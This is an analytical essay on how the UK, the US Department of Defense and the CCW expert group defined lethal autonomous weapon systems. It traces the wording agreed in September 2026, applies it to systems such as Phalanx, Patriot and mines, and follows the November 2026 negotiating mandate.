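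The Ministry of Defence replied within weeks that it had "no plans to change the definition" and that the GGE was still working on the matter, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018). The government's formal response in June repeated the refusal. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the United Nations, found this "highly surprising", since the ministry had admitted in its own doctrine that its definition differed from those of other countries. In a November debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), a peer complained that the government was still waiting for the GGE, which had agreed only to keep talking. The committee thought Britain was helping to delay the international definition that the government was waiting for.

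The UK changed its definition in September 2022, when the Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (2022) replaced the 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft. It uses NATO's definitions, which describe an automated system much as the old doctrine did. Under these definitions, an autonomous system decides and acts to reach desired goals, within defined parameters, based on acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness", and its course of action may be unpredictable. The machine no longer has to understand what its commander wants, so a weapon that relies on machine learning might now count as autonomous, while Phalanx presumably remains automated.

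Britain kept its pledge after the change. The new doctrine describes fully autonomous weapons as "systems with no human involvement at all" and states that none exist. It also says that a person is always involved in setting a weapon's parameters, and if that is so, no British weapon can ever be fully autonomous. The new wording therefore excludes existing weapons because a person helped set their parameters beforehand, whereas the old wording excluded them because they lacked the level of understanding it required.

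A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, reported in December 2023 that Britain still had no operational definition of AWS. It proposed one definition for "fully" autonomous weapons, which closely follows the American wording, and another for "partially" autonomous weapons. The UK government declined to adopt any official definition in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It feared that campaigners would treat one as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and called this "a threat to UK Defence interests". It also worried that a ban could cover a weapon capable of acting autonomously even if its users never let it do so.

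The second worry has some basis, as Patriot's two modes show, but a treaty could address it by regulating the mode in use. The first worry is about what other states might do with a definition, and better wording would not remove it. A peer drew the opposite conclusion in April 2024, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), arguing that the lack of a definition lets Britain assert that it has no fully autonomous weapons.

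### The US directive of 2012 and its 2023 revision

The Pentagon reissued its directive on 25 January 2023 with small changes to the 2012 definition. At the end of the first sentence, "by a human operator" became "by an operator". Similarly, "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised", and "further human input" became "further operator input". The operator must still be human, because the new glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

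The other addition is in the second sentence, which mentions supervised weapons. In 2012 that sentence began "This includes", and it now begins "This includes, but is not limited to". Weapons without a supervisor already met the first sentence in 2012, so the new words only prevent readers from thinking that the definition is limited to supervised weapons. Neither change altered which weapons the definition covers.

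Other entries in the 2023 glossary matter more for real weapons. "Target selection" is now the "identification" of a target for engagement, where the 2012 text had "determination". The change slightly favours a reading in which recognising a target is enough to count as selecting it. A "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a general class or a particular model. This supports classing Harpy as autonomous, because its targets are a type of radar, not a specific group.

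The approval rules changed more than the definition did. The U.S. Department of Defense directive now requires senior approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless an exemption applies, so a developer cannot avoid review by pointing to the semi-autonomous mode. But it added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that target equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. A participant at the ICRC's 2016 meeting was troubled by the prospect of a system like Trophy on an unmanned vehicle. Such a system could now skip senior review if an operator supervised it. The directive still does not cover mines.

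Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for removing several references to "control" from the text. An official told the group that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The group also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the directive's review by senior officials. The directive, with its broad definition, had by then been in effect for more than six years.

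### Did the definition cause the deadlock?

Several participants blamed the lack of a definition for the slow progress. Russia described this lack in 2018 as part of the GGE's main problem, and China wrote in 2022 that a definition was "the key" to negotiating any practical controls. Taddeo and Blanchard, more cautiously, list political will, competing interests and defence postures among the causes, and argue that the lack of a shared understanding made them all worse.

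The rival explanation is that some states did not want new law and could use the consensus rule to prevent it. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law at the April 2018 session, which 84 countries attended. About two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for new law at that time. Yet *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) reports that a majority of states already regarded a legally binding instrument as the best option in November 2017. Under majority voting, that might have been enough to open negotiations.

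Disagreement over the definition does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement on what to do. The American and ICRC definitions are nearly the same, but the ICRC came to support a treaty and the United States opposed one. More than 70 countries supported a treaty without sharing a definition. The British government refused to define AWS because it feared a ban, so its opposition to new law helped to cause the lack of a definition.

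The dispute over existing weapons still had some effect. A government that depends on missile defences had good reason to resist a ban whose scope nobody could state, and some of the undecided European states may have been in that position. But the two-tier approach had largely answered that concern by 2023, and the United States still preferred voluntary commitments, though its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct had also won little support. The unsettled definition mostly gave opponents of new law a respectable reason to wait. Their opposition, combined with the consensus rule, explains the deadlock better than the definition does.

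## The wording agreed in September 2026, and what it left open

In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the GGE to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments that opposed new law could work on the wording without endorsing it. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, produced a draft during the second session of 2024 and revised it for two years. Diplomats call it the rolling text. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the task, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

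The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains the characterization, the group's working description of LAWS. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes its opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The wording differs in several places from the group's draft from nine months earlier, *Rolling text* (2025).

| | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
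|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Effect | None stated, apart from the word "lethal" in the name | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
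| Human role | No intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |

Three subparagraphs qualify the opening sentence. Subparagraph (a) covers which human decisions take a weapon out of the class, (b) covers uses that kill nobody, and (c) covers later changes to the wording.

### "Identify" and "operating together"

The US and ICRC definitions refer to selecting and then engaging or attacking targets. The rolling text at first treated identification as an alternative to selection, but by December 2025 a weapon had to identify, select and engage targets to meet the definition. Norway called this "a big concession" on 31 August, the first day of the last session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A weapon now falls outside the definition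 if a person identifies the target, even if the machine does the rest. South Africa wanted the stricter wording "positively identify". Norway objected that this would exclude weapons that identify their targets badly, and that these are the more worrying ones.

Governments disagreed about what the phrase "functionally integrated" should cover. Russia and Pakistan wanted to include systems whose sensors, computers and weapons sit in separate units. Israel feared that the phrase would also take in outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. On the afternoon of 31 August, the chair replaced the phrase with "operate together". According to the United Nations transcript, he said the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning" in simpler language.

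Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. On his reading, functional integration covered only components that a weapon needs to work. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Components can "operate together" much more loosely. In a military network, one sensor may find a target today and a different one tomorrow, so nobody can say in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon. Sari adds that individual sensors might fall within the characterization merely because they could contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to give them an Article 36 legal review.

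The last step is the weakest, because the adopted sentence requires the combination to be capable of the three functions. A radar that only supplies data cannot engage anything. Australia also told the meeting that the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that feed information to a weapon. But Sari's point about shifting networks still holds despite the chair's assurance. The new phrase was accepted partly because it does not settle how close the connection has to be.

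### "Capable of" and "loss of life"

China, India and Israel wanted the characterization to depend on what a system was designed to do. China cited a munition for lighting up a battlefield, which might kill someone by accident, and proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The chair replied that the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun had turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove and that most weapons are built to produce a physical effect, whatever they hit. On the last day, the chair stated for the record that the characterization "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed", according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

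Lethality was harder to agree on. Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention "causing death to a person", while the United States, India and Israel asked for "with lethal force". Panama pointed out that IHL does not define lethal force, and asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would fall outside the definition. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland "force". The chair said he needed a reference to lethal force to get consensus. He did not want the text to describe a result, because nobody knows whether a weapon will kill until after it has fired.

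Yet the adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", describes a result. The chair addressed this on the last day by stating that "capable of" governs everything after it, "including the manner of engagement". A weapon therefore qualifies if it could kill, even if in a given attack it only destroys an empty vehicle. Subparagraph (b) supports this reading, since it keeps a weapon in the class when someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. No delegation contradicted the chair when he invited comments. His statement is good evidence of what the group understood, but it does not bind a government that later reads the words differently.

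### Which human decisions take a weapon out of the class

The words "human being operating the system" narrow the group of people whose intervention counts. A programmer who wrote the targeting software years ago is not operating the weapon. The December draft had made the same point in a separate clause, which said that a system stays in the class even if a person sets the parameters of a target. That clause survived in substance in subparagraph (a), which still said on the last day that a weapon stays in the class when a human being determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof".

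By then, however, the wording also excluded a system when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack themselves determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Brazil understood this exception as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which steer themselves to a target that someone has chosen.

The argument was about the word "group", which the ICRC warned could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. An operator could then choose "tanks", leave the machine to find and attack them, and claim to have determined the target. Pakistan said that this reading would make the exception undo the rule. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* makes a related point about the legal duty to verify targets: knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher.

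The chair refused to change the wording to "group of specific targets", which the ICRC and several states preferred, but he largely adopted their interpretation. On the last day he said that a specific group is one the personnel themselves have determined, such as "a particular formation". If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the exception does not apply.

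Brazil also raised the problem of time. A munition sent after one specific target might circle for hours or days, while the situation its operator had assessed changes. Brazil wanted the exception to require people to determine the time and circumstances of the engagement as well. The chair suggested "the moment of engagement", but Singapore objected that nobody can specify the exact moment at which even an ordinary torpedo will strike. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances" and the United States "the timing of the attack". Türkiye opposed any such addition because it would bring more weapons into the class. When the chair explained the exception on the last day, he spoke only about the choice of targets.

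The December draft's other safeguard, the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", was also still in the text in the final week. By then, subparagraph (c) allowed for including types of systems as well as excluding them. On the last day, Türkiye cited (c) to support its understanding that the characterization is "without prejudice to future understandings". Governments that want an exemption for their missile defences can therefore still ask for one, but the opening sentence does not contain one.

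### Phalanx, Patriot and a mine

Phalanx appears to be a LAWS under paragraph 25. It performs all three functions by itself, and it keeps that capability even when a crew could stop it. It can also kill, since it can fire at a piloted aircraft. The crew sets the criteria for a threat, but under the chair's interpretation, setting criteria is not enough for the exception to apply.

Some governments will resist that result. Czechia asked states to avoid interpretations that automatically cover air and missile defences or the systems that protect vehicles. A government could argue that a crew that sees a salvo on its radar and then switches Phalanx to automatic has determined a specific group of targets. That argument is plausible for that salvo, but much less so when the crew leaves the gun on to fire at whatever arrives. Norway saw no harm in including close-in guns, because they raise no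 particular concern about human control and the characterization prohibits nothing.

The opening sentence covers a Patriot battery in either mode, because it is based on what the system can do. The exception depends on what people do in a particular attack, so a battery may leave the class for an engagement in which an operator chooses the target, but it stays in the class when it is in automatic mode. This partly addresses the British concern of 2024 about weapons that could act autonomously but whose users never let them.

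The agreed wording does not settle whether a person who approves a machine's proposal has determined the target. In the case of the British Tornado, an operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification. If that counts as determining the target, the battery was not acting as a LAWS, but if determining a target requires some independent judgement, it was. The chair did not address this question in the explanations on the last day, although it matters for every weapon that recommends targets to a person.

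A simple pressure mine can kill without human intervention, but it is doubtful that it identifies anything. It reacts to weight, and a soldier, a farmer and a cow may all be heavy enough to set it off. The ordinary meaning of "identify" suggests more than responding to pressure, so adding that word gives states a reason to leave simple mines out. One could still call the weight threshold a target characteristic, and Chile stressed that the text is not restricted to systems that use artificial intelligence. CAPTOR and Harpy fit the text far better because they match what they detect against stored signatures.

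The British delegation assumed that mines were outside the class, and it opposed "moment of engagement" because the phrase might bring in mines and other munitions already in use. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the chair's reading of the exception, since a soldier who lays a mine does not know who or what will set it off. The case for excluding mines is stronger if they do not identify targets, or if states accept China's argument that talks on emerging technologies should leave out old weapons that other rules already govern.

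### Is the characterization too broad?

Lundgren and Wood think so. They object that many systems built only to attack equipment are "capable of" causing loss of life, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. The chair's explanation supports this reading, because he ruled out any test based on purpose. On that reading, the lethality condition excludes little except jammers, some cyber weapons and similar systems. It would still exclude one of their examples, a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda, which they think a definition based only on "select and engage" might cover.

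They propose a base definition, to which users add modules for their purpose. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. This condition keeps broken weapons within the definition, whereas a strict reading of "capable of" would exclude them. Modules could specify, for instance, whether a weapon targets people or equipment.

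Their starting point is even broader than paragraph 25, since it has no lethality condition and no exception for specific targets. They object to breadth only in a finished definition. The chair called his text a working characterization, and France defended its breadth by pointing out that the prohibitions and restrictions come later in the report. That is a good answer where bans are concerned, and it follows the logic of the two-tier approach.

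That argument is less convincing for the other measures. The December draft called for states to limit the duration, area and number of engagements of LAWS in general, whether the weapon was a ship's gun or a drone that targets people. A module for weapons that target people would let states write stricter rules for the drone without changing those for the gun. Sri Lanka and the Holy See asked for a specific prohibition on weapons that target people, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained on 31 August that the elements did not address them.

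### What the last session removed

The final meeting ran past midnight, but the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", so the report is dated 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down". Austria, which supported the report, told the preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted "important paragraphs". It did not identify the delegations or the paragraphs.

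In August, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the prohibition on using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and to keep the requirements that the systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Türkiye complained that the draft increasingly said "must" where it had said "should", and that it borrowed language from Additional Protocol I, which Türkiye has not joined. It also wanted to restore a sentence saying that human control does not mean constant direct control.

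On the last day Türkiye still counted at least six paragraphs with "must", including the one on effects that people cannot anticipate. It accepted them on the understanding that they only restate existing obligations. It also put its point about constant control on the record, which suggests that the sentence had not been restored. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report kept prohibitions, a requirement of "control and human judgment", measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. He called it "a monumental result". The group had never before agreed on so much, but the text was weaker than the one it had started the week with.

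### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide on further work. On 31 August, Brazil, speaking for 39 parties, had called the June version of the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that it wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

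Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries had asked for a draft protocol by 2027. Schialer and the conference's president-designate then consulted governments privately.

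*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the main account of how the wording changed. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, 16 November, and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold also blames the United States in his title.

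The new task goes slightly further than the old one, because the GGE had to formulate only elements of an instrument and states now have to produce the instrument itself. But they have not agreed that it will be binding. Løvold notes that a later CCW meeting would have to adopt it as a binding protocol, and any party could delay that step. Paragraph 25 may define the scope of either a treaty or a voluntary text, and governments will probably argue about its exceptions differently once they know which.

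### The American directive

The exception in paragraph 25 resembles the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and the chair's example of a specific group is nearly the same as the one in the 2023 directive. Unlike the agreed wording, the directive also covers non-lethal weapons and does not list identification as a separate function.

The American definition may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 reportedly ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September. On 3 November Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 wording as the Pentagon's definition, which is only indirect evidence that it remained in force. There is no sign yet of how a revised definition would differ.
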